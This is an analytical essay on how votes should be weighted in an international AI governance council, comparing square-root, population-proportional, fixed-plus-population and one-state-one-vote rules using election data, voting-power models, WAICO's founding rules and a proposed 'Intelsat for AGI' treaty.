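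*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) gives a best-fitting exponent of −0.16 for the presidential vote, with a standard error of 0.03, so −0.5 is far outside the plausible range. In every other data set, the exponent was also closer to 0 than to −0.5, and overall the margins shrank roughly as n^−0.1. A 1/√n curve can't fit such data because it would need either landslides in every small state or near-ties in every large one. The chance of casting a decisive vote therefore fell roughly as n^−0.9, much closer to 1/n than to 1/√n, and Gelman and colleagues concluded that weights in proportion to population are "basically fair".

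They also showed that the square-root pattern is missing from real elections because opinion is correlated within states. For each presidential election, they took the results in the 435 congressional districts, removed the nationwide swing, and assigned the districts at random to imaginary states of the same sizes as the real ones, which removed whatever the districts of a real state had in common. In the shuffled data, the best-fitting exponent was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that Penrose's assumption predicts. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, and if it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary about a sixth as much. It varies more than that because Californians' votes move together.

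Other methods give similar results. Gelman and colleagues simulated the 2000 presidential election 500 times, adding random shocks to the actual results at the national, regional, state and district levels. Voters in New Mexico had much more power than those in Massachusetts because New Mexico's race was close, but voting power was not strongly related to state size. In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter (2001) counted elections decided by one vote. They found that the frequency of such margins fell in inverse relation to the size of the election, except among the smallest American contests.

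Ties are too rare for their probability to be estimated by counting them. Among about 20,000 contested US House elections over a century, none was tied, but about 500 finished within 1,000 votes. If margins within that range were evenly spread, the expected number of ties would be about 0.25, or one per 80,000 elections.

This is good evidence against the coin-toss model of voting and weaker evidence about an AI council. Most of the data are American, and US states share parties, media and candidates more than India and Singapore do. The European elections come closest to a vote among separate nations. All the elections, American and European, are contests between parties, which can move towards the voters they lack, whereas a proposed safety standard stays as written while citizens make up their minds. The margins also combine a state's lasting lean with swings around its usual position.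 Utah's presidential vote, for example, is lopsided because the state always leans Republican. Gelman and colleagues would not give a state extra weight to compensate for a lasting lean, and the formula above assumes there isn't one.

A small correction remains, since large elections were slightly closer than small ones. If the national swing shrinks with population as N^−α, then a citizen's chance of being pivotal at home, which is proportional to 1/(Nσ), falls as 1/N^(1−α). To offset this, a state's power must grow as N^(1−α). The square-root rule and the population rule are the two ends of this family:

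| Rate at which swings shrink (α) | Fair power grows as | India's fair power, Singapore = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (same swing everywhere) | N | 242 |
| 0.1 (all the election data, roughly) | N^0.9 | 140 |
| 0.16 (US presidential votes) | N^0.84 | 100 |
| 0.5 (coin tosses) | √N | 15.5 |

Gelman and colleagues mention a 0.9-power rule but hesitate to recommend it because it lacks the "Platonic appeal" of the square-root and proportional rules, and because they consider simple proportionality close enough. That seems right for American states, but the difference is considerable for countries as far apart in population as India and Singapore. India would have 242 times Singapore's weight under proportionality and 140 times under the 0.9-power rule.

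### Are large countries more varied inside?

The best reply in defence of square-root weights is that σ should fall as population grows. A country of 1,450 million contains more regions, religions, languages and industries than a city-state, and a shock that moves opinion in one part may leave the rest unchanged or move it the other way. If enough of these movements cancel, large countries will have small swings and square-root weights will again give citizens equal influence.

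In *On the Weights of Nations* (2006), Barberà and Jackson derive the voting weights that maximise citizens' total expected welfare. This aim differs from equalising influence but leads to a similar question. A state's best weight is the expected surplus of citizens on its majority side over those on its minority side. If 62% want a measure and 38% don't, the surplus is 24% of the population. To estimate the typical surplus, Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocs that decide independently of each other and whose members always agree.

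In one of their two cases, every bloc is the same size, so larger countries have more blocs. With blocs of a million people, India has 1,450 and Singapore has six. The typical surplus is about 30 million people in India and 1.9 million in Singapore. The ratio is close to the 15.5 of the coin-toss model, so weights should follow the square root of population. In the other case, every country has the same number of blocs, so larger countries have larger blocs. With 30 blocs per country, each bloc contains about 48 million people in India and 200,000 in Singapore. The typical surplus is then the same percentage of the population in both countries, so the best weights are proportional to population.

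Compatriots may therefore agree strongly with one another without undermining the square-root rule, provided that the groups who agree are no bigger in large countries than in small ones. If those groups were blocs of a million people, national votes would swing by 1.3 points in India and 20 points in Singapore. But if American and European elections are a guide, with margins shrinking as N^−0.1 to N^−0.16, Singapore's swing should be only about 1.7 to 2.4 times India's. Real countries thus look much more like the case with a fixed number of blocs, though a firmer answer would require comparing swings in very large and very small countries on the same questions.

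Opinion can also be correlated at many levels at once. Gelman and colleagues model a country as a tree that branches into regions, then towns, and so on down to individual voters. Each point in the tree takes the opinion of the one above it, but with some probability switches to the opposite. With ten branches at each level and a switching probability of 15%, national margins shrink as N^−0.16, as in the presidential data. If the probability is above about 34%, opinion at the top hardly reaches individual voters, and margins shrink as 1/√N again. Gelman and colleagues don't think voters actually behave like this, and the model matches the rate of shrinkage better than the size of the margins. But it explains why real data could fall between the two rules, and why a little agreement among neighbours doesn't undermine Penrose's argument.

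### Choosing a point on a scale

Simulations by Maaser and Napel supported square-root weights for councils that choose a point on a scale instead of voting yes or no, as long as all citizens' preferences were independent. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) proved the result in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, then showed that even a slight departure from independence can overturn it.

Their model is the one used in the simulations, in which delegates take the position of their median citizen and the council adopts that of the pivotal delegate. In a large council the winning position almost always lies close to M, the middle of the range from which all opinions come. A delegate who lands far from M has practically no chance of being pivotal. Among those who land near M, a delegate's chance grows with the state's weight. The theorem combines the two: as the number of states increases, the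 pivot probabilities of any two states approach the ratio of

voting weight × density of the delegate's position at M

The density measures how often a delegate lands near the middle. As in the simulations, equal influence requires a state's chance of being pivotal to be proportional to N, so its weight must be proportional to N divided by the density at M. (Kurz and colleagues reach the same requirement by considering the effect of staying away from the polls, which shifts the national median by an amount that falls as 1/N.)

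If citizens' opinions are independent, the median opinion varies less in a larger population, so its density near the middle grows as √N, where N is the population. The median of a state four times the size of another is near the middle twice as often, so square-root weights, which give that state twice the weight, make it pivotal four times as often.

Now suppose that a citizen's preferred point is the sum of a national shift, shared with all her compatriots, and a personal part. The variance of the delegate's position is then

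(π/2) × (variance of the personal part) / N + variance of the national shift

Only the first term depends on population, and it is tiny for any real country. In Singapore, the two terms are equal if the standard deviation of the national shift is about one two-thousandth that of the personal differences. If the shift is much larger than that, delegates from all countries are equally likely to land near M. Large states then lose their advantage of being in the middle, so weights must be proportional to population.

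Kurz and colleagues tested this on the populations of the American states and of the EU's then 28 members. They gave each state a weight of N^γ and looked for the γ that came closest to equal influence. The best γ was 0.5 without national shifts, and it rose most of the way to 1 as they raised the variance of the shifts to a few millionths of the variance of personal differences. They conclude that Penrose's assumption of no shared component is a knife-edge case that needs special justification.

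The square-root rule is also sensitive to the number of options and the quota. It holds for two options and, for quite different reasons, for a continuum, but in general fails when citizens choose among, say, five. In the continuum model it also needs a simple majority, whereas most practical proposals for square-root weights came with a higher quota. There seems to be little direct evidence for the rule. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, an earlier version of the paper, notes that nobody had systematically tested whether delegates of large constituencies stand closer to the centre, as the square-root result requires.

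Even so, Kurz and colleagues do not recommend population weights for the EU. Opinion on some subjects may range over the same spectrum in every country, while on others national circumstances may dominate. They suggest that one organisation could use different weights for different subjects, perhaps square-root weights for competition policy and proportional weights for agriculture or fisheries, where members have very different amounts of farmland and coast. An AI body could in principle do the same, for example by using different weights for technical testing standards and limits on chip exports. Drafters would then have to agree on which category each proposal falls into.

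### The Shapley value as a target

Population weights do not guarantee power in proportion to population, and in a small council the difference can be large. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, therefore recommend choosing weights that make each state's Shapley value proportional to its population. If states join the yes side one at a time in random order, a state's Shapley value is the chance that its votes bring the total up to the quota.

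When national shifts are strong, a delegate's position depends mainly on the shift at home. If all countries' shifts come from the same distribution, every order of the delegates along the line is then equally likely. The pivotal delegate is the one whose weight brings the total, added up from one end of the line, to the quota. This argument also works for quotas above one half, if one accepts that the last and least enthusiastic member needed for a majority sets the terms.

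Weights in proportion to population do not always give states power in proportion to population. For example, four states might have 42%, 25%, 24% and 9% of the population. If these percentages are their weights and a simple majority decides, the largest state can pass a proposal with any one partner, and the other three can pass it together. The Shapley values, a measure of voting power, are 50% for the largest state and 16.7% for each of the others, so the state with 9% of the people has as much power as the one with 25%. Changing the weights to 40, 25, 25 and 10 gives 41.7%, 25%, 25% and 8.3%, which is close to the population shares. Sometimes no change of weights can fix the mismatch. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1968 that if an odd number of equal groups share a council with one smaller group, the smaller group has either the same power as the rest or none.

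Equal influence is easier to achieve in larger councils. For the EU's 28 members, Kurz and colleagues found that weights based on the Shapley value gave citizens more equal influence than plain population weights at every level of national difference they tried. The advantage was greater at the Treaty of Nice's 74% quota than under simple majority. The remaining inequality was already close to zero when the national shift had a standard deviation of one thousandth of the whole range of opinion.

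The ten-member AI council is a harder case. For yes-or-no decisions with a one-point swing in each country, multiplying a state's Banzhaf power by its citizens' chance of being pivotal at home gives each citizen's influence. The table shows this influence under a simple majority, in chances per 100 million.

| Member | Square-root weights | Population weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1.4 | 1.5 |
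| China | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| United States | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Indonesia | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Brazil | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Japan | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Netherlands | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| Singapore | 20.8 | 1.3 |

Population weights come much closer to equality than square-root weights. The most influential citizens have 2.6 times the influence of the least influential, instead of 15 times. Indians gain very little influence and Chinese citizens lose slightly. India and China nearly cancel each other out when they disagree, so each has a Banzhaf power of about one half under both systems. Almost all of the change comes from people in smaller countries losing influence.

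For decisions on a scale, the Shapley value is the appropriate measure. Under population weights it comes out as follows:

| Member | Share of citizens | Shapley value, simple majority | Shapley value, 60% quota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 36.3% | 31.2% | 36.1% |
| China | 35.3% | 27.3% | 35.1% |
| United States | 8.5% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Indonesia | 7.1% | 10.6% | 7.5% |
| Brazil | 5.3% | 8.7% | 7.5% |
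| Japan | 3.1% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Germany | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| United Kingdom | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Netherlands | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0 |
| Singapore | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0 |

Under a simple majority, the middle-sized members have too much power and the largest too little. A quota of 60% corrects this almost exactly for India and China. It also leaves the Netherlands and Singapore with no power, because with these populations no combination of other members falls short of 60% narrowly enough for either country's votes to close the gap. Both governments would presumably refuse to sign, although together they represent only 0.6% of the citizens.

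The outcome under population weights is worse if either China or India stays out. Without China, India would have 56% of the remaining population and, under a simple majority rule, would decide every vote alone. The same would be true of China without India. Square-root weights would leave either of them short of a majority. In a council with one dominant member, a treaty that weights votes by population would need a higher quota or a limit on any single state's votes.

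## The case for a fixed share plus a population share

Opinion in different countries also moves together, and this shared movement is the worldwide swing. A serious accident with an AI system, for example, would presumably shift opinion in Brazil and Japan in the same week. The mathematician Werner Kirsch and his co-authors Jessica Langner and Gabor Toth have studied which voting weights suit a council whose members' opinions move together. In their most relevant model, the best rule gives every state a fixed number of votes plus a number proportional to its population.

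Kirsch and his co-authors also have a different aim from Penrose, who wanted every citizen to have the same chance of deciding the outcome. They want the council's decisions to be as close as possible to those of a vote of all citizens, even if some citizens then have more influence than others.

### Measuring the gap between council and citizens

Suppose that all citizens of the member states voted on a proposal. Call the yes votes minus the no votes the popular margin, S. In the council, a state's vote χ is +1 if a majority at home favours the proposal and −1 if not. The council's margin is the sum of w × χ over all states, where w is a state's voting weight. The democracy deficit is the expected squared gap between the two margins:

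democracy deficit = average of (S − sum of w × χ)²

The average covers all the proposals that might come up, and each is assumed to be as likely as its opposite. Minimising this gap is a stricter aim than matching the yes or no of a popular vote. Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit*, defend it with the case of a public that splits 51 to 49. If the council then votes unanimously, it reaches the right decision, but the 49% may feel that nobody represents them. However, a treaty body either adopts a standard or doesn't, and the size of its majority usually has no legal effect.

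At the minimum, no small change to any state's weight can reduce the deficit. That gives one linear equation for each state i:

sum over all states j of (agreement between i and j) × w_j = tracking of i

Agreement is the chance that two states vote the same way minus the chance that they vote differently. It is 1 for a state with itself and 0 for two states that vote independently. Tracking is the average popular margin in the direction of a state's vote, with the margin counted as negative when the popular majority goes the other way. The weights solve an ordinary least-squares regression that predicts the popular margin from the states' votes. A state's weight is what its vote adds to the prediction once the other states' votes are known.

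### When only compatriots move together

If states vote independently, the agreement between any two different states is zero, and each state's equation can be solved separately. Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, showed that a state's best weight is then the expected size of its majority. If each citizen votes as if by tossing a coin, this is the second square-root rule.

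Kirsch examined two reasons why people in the same country might agree. One is a common belief that pushes everyone there towards yes or no. This is the same as the national swing, and it leads to the same range of weights, from the square root of population to population itself.

The other reason is that citizens influence each other. To model this, Kirsch borrowed the Curie-Weiss model from physics, which describes many small magnets that each tend to point the same way as the rest. The strength of this tendency is called the coupling. Any particular lopsided arrangement of votes is more likely than any particular even one, but there are far more even ones. Below a coupling of 1, their number outweighs the tendency to agree, and majorities grow as the square root of population. Above 1, the tendency to agree outweighs their number, and majorities are a fixed percentage of the population.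 Kirsch and Langner (2018), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, add that at exactly 1 the best weight grows as population to the power 3/4.

The threshold makes the model a poor description of national votes. With a coupling of 1.1, a large country would always split about 75 to 25, in one direction or the other. For the typical margin to be between 10 and 20 points, the coupling must be between 1.003 and 1.014. Real countries seem unlikely to all be so close to the threshold, and even there the model allows only one size of margin. A model with a national swing of varying size fits elections better.

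### When the whole world moves together

Kirsch and Toth's collective-bias model adds a worldwide swing to the national ones. A country's yes-share is one half, plus a worldwide swing that is the same for all countries, plus a national swing of its own. In large populations the best weight is then

weight = A × (state's share of the population) + B

where A and B are the same for every state. The term in A is there because compatriots agree with each other more than with foreigners. The fixed term B is there because a state's vote is also evidence about citizens elsewhere. Singapore's vote is as good a sign of the worldwide swing as India's, since India's larger population doesn't make its national swing any smaller.

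The ten-member AI council shows how the equations produce this. Let the worldwide swing and every national swing follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Any two states then vote the same way on two thirds of proposals, so their agreement is 1/3. The popular margin, as a percentage of all citizens, averages 1.54 points in the direction of India's vote and 1.13 points in the direction of Singapore's. That is a small difference for two countries whose populations differ by a factor of about 240. With W for the total weight, each state's equation is

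(2/3) × w + (1/3) × W = tracking

Adding the ten equations gives W = 3.10, so India's weight is 0.76 and Singapore's is 0.14, or 24.3% and 4.6% of the total. The subtraction removes most of Singapore's tracking, because the other nine votes already reflect much of the worldwide swing.

If the two kinds of swing follow the same continuous distribution, whatever its shape, Kirsch and Toth's formulas put the fixed part at M/(2M + 2) of all votes, where M is the number of states. That is 45% in a council of ten and almost half in a body of 193. Without a worldwide swing, there is no fixed part and weights are proportional to population.

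Kirsch and Toth point out that the US Electoral College has the same form, with two electors for each state plus a number that follows its population, and they believe theirs is the first theoretical justification for it. The theorem supports this form better than it supports the Electoral College's actual proportions. Fixed electors make up about 19% of the total, but the right share would be 49% if the nationwide swing were as large as the swings within individual states. In one version of the model, where every swing up to some limit is equally likely, 19% is right only if the nationwide swing is about an eighth as large as the state swings.

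*Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (Kirsch and Toth, 2021) applies the magnet model to citizens who respond to people in other countries as well as to compatriots. If the influence is weak and positive, the best weight is a fixed term plus a term proportional to the square root of population. With ten states and a coupling at half its critical value, the fixed part is about 19% of the votes. So a fixed share appears whether compatriots act like coin tosses or swing together, as long as some opinion is shared across borders. It is still disputed whether the rest should follow population or its square root, but the evidence on national swings favours population.

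### Negative weights and weights that don't matter

The equations sometimes give the smallest states a negative weight, so a yes vote from their delegates would count against a proposal. In the collective-bias model, the fixed term is positive if states' majorities tend to be larger on the issues where states agree, and negative if they tend to be smaller.

Suppose the worldwide swing always moves a country's margin 4 points towards yes or no, and the country's national swing moves it either 2 or 20 points in either direction. When the world leans towards yes, a country's margin is equally likely to be +24, +6, +2 or −16 points. Countries that vote with the worldwide swing have an average majority of 10.7 points, and those that vote against it have an average majority of 16. A council with ordinary weights therefore overstates the popular margin when most of its members agree. A small state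 usually votes with the others, so subtracting its vote corrects part of the error. In the ten-member council, these swings would give negative weights to Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Singapore, and Japan's weight would be barely positive.

Hostility between countries has a similar effect in the magnet model. If a yes in one country makes citizens elsewhere lean towards no, a small state's yes is mainly evidence of opposition abroad, which its own citizens are too few to outweigh.

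No government would accept a negative weight, and one that did would have an incentive to vote against its real preference. When the equations give a negative weight, no real council can reach the minimum deficit. This is probably not a serious problem for the proposal, since negative weights require rather unusual patterns of opinion. Kirsch and Toth prove that they cannot occur if the worldwide and national swings follow the same distribution, and with bell curves they cannot occur at any mixture of the two.

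At the other extreme, the worldwide swing always outweighs the national ones, so all states vote the same way and any set of positive weights produces the same decision. Kirsch and Langner reached this result for a single common belief shared by all citizens of a union. In the equations, all agreements become 1 and every state has the same equation, which fixes only the total of the weights. When the worldwide and national swings are equal in size, the council is still far from this extreme. In a council of ten, every number of yes votes from none to ten is then equally likely, so the members are unanimous on two proposals in eleven, compared with one in 512 if the states were independent.

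In Kirsch and Toth's magnet model, when there are two strongly hostile camps, states in the same camp always vote together. Only the difference between the camps' total weights then matters, so each camp can divide its weight among its members as it likes.

### Estimating the model from votes

To use any of these formulas, drafters need to know how strongly citizens influence one another. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) explains how to estimate this strength, called the coupling, by maximum likelihood, which here means choosing the value that makes the model's average squared margin match the one observed in past votes. The exact calculation requires summing over every possible pattern of votes, which is infeasible for a whole country. In *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure*, Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth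 (2025) replace the sum with a formula for large populations and use it to estimate the best weights.

Their result also shows that such weights would be fragile. When populations are large, countries with a coupling above 1 receive almost all the votes. If India's coupling were 0.9 and Singapore's 1.1, Singapore's best weight would be about 31 times India's, because nearly all of India's majorities would be tiny. A modest error in estimating either coupling could drastically change the distribution of votes.

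The other difficulty is a lack of data, because countries rarely vote on the same questions. Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth (2025), in *Reconstructing the Probability Measure of a Curie-Weiss Model*, adapted the method to surveys of a small sample in each country, which makes the estimate less precise. These papers all assume that citizens of different countries don't influence each other, but that influence is what produces a fixed share.

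Ballesteros, Franco Cordova and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing the Probability Measure of a Multi-group Curie-Weiss Model with Interacting Groups*, drop that assumption for two groups. In general, M interacting groups have M(M + 1)/2 couplings, which is 55 for ten states and 18,721 for 193. They simulated repeated votes in two groups of 100 people and tested whether the results revealed the link between the groups:

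| Strength of the link | 20 votes | 100 votes | 500 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 62% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 17% | 71% |

Each percentage is the share of simulations that detected the link when influence within each group was moderate. Larger groups would help little with this test, because its power depends mainly on the number of separate votes. An AI body would therefore need comparable answers from its members on perhaps hundreds of questions before it could estimate the fixed share.

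### Equal influence under a worldwide swing

When opinion moves worldwide, supporters of equal influence need a different calculation to decide whether they should also want a fixed share, because an even split at home is then related to what happens in the council.

Let ω be the standard deviation of the worldwide swing and σ that of each national swing. A country's yes-share varies with both, so a citizen's chance of being pivotal at home is about 1/(N√(2π(σ² + ω²))), where N is her country's population. If both standard deviations are one percentage point, adding the worldwide swing lowers an Indian citizen's chance from 2.8 to 1.9 in 100 million. The chance falls by the same factor, √2, in every country.

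If a state splits evenly, its national swing and the worldwide swing must have cancelled out, so the worldwide swing was probably small. Its standard deviation on such issues is ωσ/√(σ² + ω²), or 0.71 points instead of 1. Opinion in other states is then closer to even than usual, so the council is more likely to be divided. In a council of three states with one vote each, the other two disagree with each other on 33% of all proposals, but on 39% of those that split the third state evenly.

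This effect is equally strong in large and small countries. The formula for the remaining worldwide swing does not include N, so an even split in Singapore is as informative about the world as one in India. For citizens to have equal influence, a state's chance of being pivotal, given an even split at home, must still be proportional to its population.

This chance is the state's Banzhaf power if there is no worldwide swing, and its Shapley value if the worldwide swing is much larger than the national ones. In the second case, an even split at home means the worldwide swing has cancelled the country's national swing. Another state then votes yes only if its national swing is more favourable than this country's. Every ordering of the national swings is equally likely, so the state is pivotal as often as it would be if states joined a coalition in random order, which is how the Shapley value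 is defined.

Population weights therefore do about as well in the ten-member council as they did before. Without a worldwide swing, the most influential citizens have 2.6 times the influence of the least influential under a simple majority. When such a swing dominates, an American has 2.2 times the influence of a Chinese citizen and about 3.2 times that of a Singaporean. The Singaporean's influence is low because Singapore is pivotal in only one of the 512 ways the other nine members can divide. These gaps come from the small number of members.

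The argument assumes that national swings are the same size in every country. With or without a worldwide swing, a citizen's influence in a large council is proportional to her state's weight divided by Nσ, where N is the state's population and σ is the size of its national swing. If σ shrinks slightly as countries grow, as the election data suggest, fair weights rise a little more slowly than population, but they still include no fixed share. If there were only a worldwide swing and no national ones, random differences between individual voters would decide close votes, and fair weights would again be proportional to the square root of population.

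Regional swings are harder to deal with. An even split in Germany may be strong evidence about opinion in the Netherlands but weak evidence about opinion in Indonesia, so the effect would differ between countries. The argument also assumes that worldwide opinion is as likely to lean towards no as towards yes.

The fixed share therefore comes from the change of aim. It makes the council's margin a better estimate of the popular margin, because a small state's vote is useful evidence about the opinions of people who live elsewhere. It gives Singaporeans more influence but not Indians, so it doesn't make citizens' influence more equal.

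### Half the votes shared equally

A simple scheme for the ten-member council would divide half the votes equally among the states and the other half by population. Each state would get 5% of the votes plus half its share of the total population. If swings in opinion follow a bell curve, this split is best when the worldwide swing is about 1.2 times as large as the national ones.

The next table compares the democracy deficits of several rules, with the lowest possible deficit set to 100. Multiplying all weights by the same number changes the deficit without changing any decision, so the table uses the multiple that gives each rule its lowest deficit.

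| Weights | No worldwide swing | Worldwide swing equal to national swings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half equal, half by population | 119 | 100 |
| Square root of population | 118 | 102 |
| Proportional to population | 100 | 120 |
| One state, one vote | 211 | 136 |

Square-root weights do almost exactly as well as the half-and-half scheme in both cases, which is surprising because neither case satisfies Penrose's assumption. The two sets of weights are similar for every member except the Netherlands and Singapore. If drafters are unsure how much opinion moves worldwide, the deficit gives them little reason to prefer either rule.

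The two schemes differ more clearly in citizen influence. With one-point national swings and no worldwide swing, a Singaporean would have about 42 times an Indian's influence under the half-and-half scheme, compared with 15 times under square-root weights. If the worldwide swing dominated, the ratio under the half-and-half scheme would still be about 37.

The EU's double majority also mixes equality of states with population, but it applies them as two separate tests. In the ten-member council, 55% of the members means six states, and the test of 65% of the population gives India and China a veto each, because without China the others have only 64.7% of the citizens. The EU has a further clause that a blocking minority must include at least four members. With this clause, seven yes votes are enough whatever the population behind them. The table gives each member's Banzhaf power:

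| Member | Half-and-half weight | Power, half-and-half | Power, EU-style rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 23.1% | 51.2% | 30.1% |
| China | 22.6% | 48.0% | 30.1% |
| United States | 9.3% | 21.5% | 16.4% |
| Indonesia | 8.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% |
| Brazil | 7.7% | 17.6% | 16.4% |
| Japan | 6.6% | 12.9% | 16.4% |
| Germany | 6.1% | 12.1% | 16.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.9% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Netherlands | 5.2% | 9.8% | 16.4% |
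| Singapore | 5.1% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

The EU-style rule gives Singapore the same power as the United States. A Singaporean would have about 130 times an Indian's influence, so the rule is further from equal influence than the half-and-half scheme. It also makes proposals harder to pass. If states vote independently, 24% pass, compared with half under the half-and-half scheme with a simple majority. A worldwide swing in opinion as large as the national ones would raise that 24% to 39%, because states would vote the same way more often.

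The double majority works differently in the EU, where no member has a third of the population and many combinations of states can meet or miss the 65% population threshold. With India and China as members, population matters only when exactly six members vote yes, and the proposal then passes only if both are among the six.

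## The case against equalising citizens through state votes

Square-root weights, population weights and the fixed share are all justified by their effects on individual citizens. Many governments would reject that standard. Some hold that states are the members of an international body and deserve equal votes whatever their size. Others want votes to depend on money or technical capability, because the countries that build frontier AI may otherwise stay away. Some democratic theorists want citizens to be equal but would bring them together directly instead of through governments.

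### One state, one vote

The UN Charter rests on the "sovereign equality" of the organisation's members, and each of the 193 has one vote in the General Assembly. Defenders of this rule point out that states make the promises. A government signs a treaty on behalf of its state, which takes on the duties and answers for any breach, and the treaty binds a country of 70,000 people as tightly as one of a billion. If larger countries had more votes, they could write obligations for smaller ones, which is what sovereignty is meant to prevent. On this view, a citizen has a say in world affairs through her own government, and it doesn't matter that a Singaporean is more likely than an Indian to tip a council vote.

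Equal votes are also the usual arrangement. Early international organisations required unanimity because diplomats thought that nobody could impose a decision on a sovereign state. Technical unions adopted majority voting in the nineteenth century, as states were willing to give up their vetoes over narrow tasks. In the decades after the Second World War, about 45% of organisations used majority voting, 35% used unanimity and only 20% used weights, according to figures in Forethought's informal survey of voting structures.

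The General Assembly has already applied its one-state-one-vote rule to AI. On 12 February 2026 it appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States objected and asked for a recorded vote. The United States had only one vote, and the appointments went through. Important questions need two thirds of the members present and voting, a majority that the 129 least populous members could supply while representing about 8% of the world's people.

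China chose equal votes for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. According to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*, Chinese officials presented the proposal in terms of national sovereignty and equality, with each member free to develop AI to suit its own circumstances.

Reports differ on how many founding members WAICO has, mostly because the list has grown. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counted the 29 that signed in Shanghai on 16 July. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) adds eight that joined shortly afterwards (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam), for a total of 37. Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports that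 on 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman put the number at 38 without naming the newcomer. He called all 38 founding members, while SESEC uses that term only for the original 29. Of the ten states in the imaginary council, only China, Indonesia and Brazil are members.

According to Magliveras's (2026) reading of the public founding agreement, a Council takes the decisions. Two thirds of the member states make a quorum, and the Council must first seek consensus. If it still has none "after every effort has been exhausted", two thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision. Votes are unweighted, so China and Dominica have one each.

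With 38 members, a quorum is 26 and 18 votes can pass a decision, so fewer than half of the members can decide for the whole body. (For the original 29, a quorum of 20 would need 14 in favour. Magliveras gives 13, but that is only 65% of 20.) The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, and China was the first to ratify, in November. In a body of three, two members make a quorum, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone.

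The Council is to set members' contributions using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, which has ten plus one for the least developed countries, and it may also consider each member's capacity to pay. A rich member will probably pay many times more than a poor one, though each has one vote.

Equal votes for states give citizens very unequal influence. China has about 20,000 times as many people as Dominica. If citizens voted independently, with even odds either way, a Dominican would have about 140 times a Chinese citizen's influence in WAICO. If opinion instead swung nationally, by the same amount in each country, she would have about 20,000 times as much. China has more than 40% of the people in the 37 named countries and less than 3% of the votes. If all 37 voted, 25 could pass a decision, and the 25 smallest have roughly 13% of the members' total population.

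The main objection to equal votes is that such a small share of people could decide for the rest. Defenders can reply that the Council votes only after consensus has failed, that a member can leave on a year's notice, and that most of WAICO's work places little burden on members. Its functions are all civilian and include training, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and aligning technical standards. This is a good reply for WAICO as it stands. It would be weaker if the Council began to adopt binding rules, which Magliveras thinks possible, and weaker still for a body that could halt a training run. A majority made up of states with no frontier developers could then order the few states that have them to stop, and those few would presumably leave or ignore the order.

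China also seems unlikely to have given up much influence by accepting a single vote, since it proposed the organisation, hosts it and has far more AI capability than most other members. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist or will lead to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". Influence of that sort cannot be measured by calculating voting power.

### Votes that follow stake or capability

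Giving every citizen equal influence in a council achieves little if the countries that build frontier AI refuse to join. Those countries can act alone, so they will want enough control to make joining worthwhile. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this reasoning, using Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as its model. According to the note, the United States could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control for the public relations benefits of an international body. The note is tentative, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong and does not plan to pursue this line of research.

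"Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Votes would be based on equity, with 52% going to the United States and 15% shared among the other eight founders. Later members, including companies, could buy 23%, though companies would get no votes. The last 10% would be for countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves.

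Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States decides them alone. Its Banzhaf power is 1, and every other member's is 0.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which company builds the system, what limits to set on the values it learns, when to deploy a model or release its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and whether to amend the treaty. The other members together have at most 48% of the votes, so the United States can block any major decision. It cannot pass one alone, because it also needs the agreement of five of the other eight founders, so any four of them can block a decision too.

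How much the two-thirds vote adds to this depends on which shares carry votes, and the proposal does not settle that. It bars companies from voting, and it is unclear whether countries in good standing, which are not members, would vote with their 10%. If only voting shares count towards the total, the possibilities range widely:

| Shares that carry votes | United States | All nine founders |
| --- | --- | --- |
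| All shares | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 58% | 74% |
| Founders' shares and the 10%, before other countries buy any | 68% | 87% |
| Founders' shares only | 78% | 100% |

If all shares vote, the founders together exceed the threshold by a third of a percentage point, so if one refused, the others would normally need votes from later members. If no other country has bought shares, the United States passes the threshold alone, and only the founders' test restrains it.

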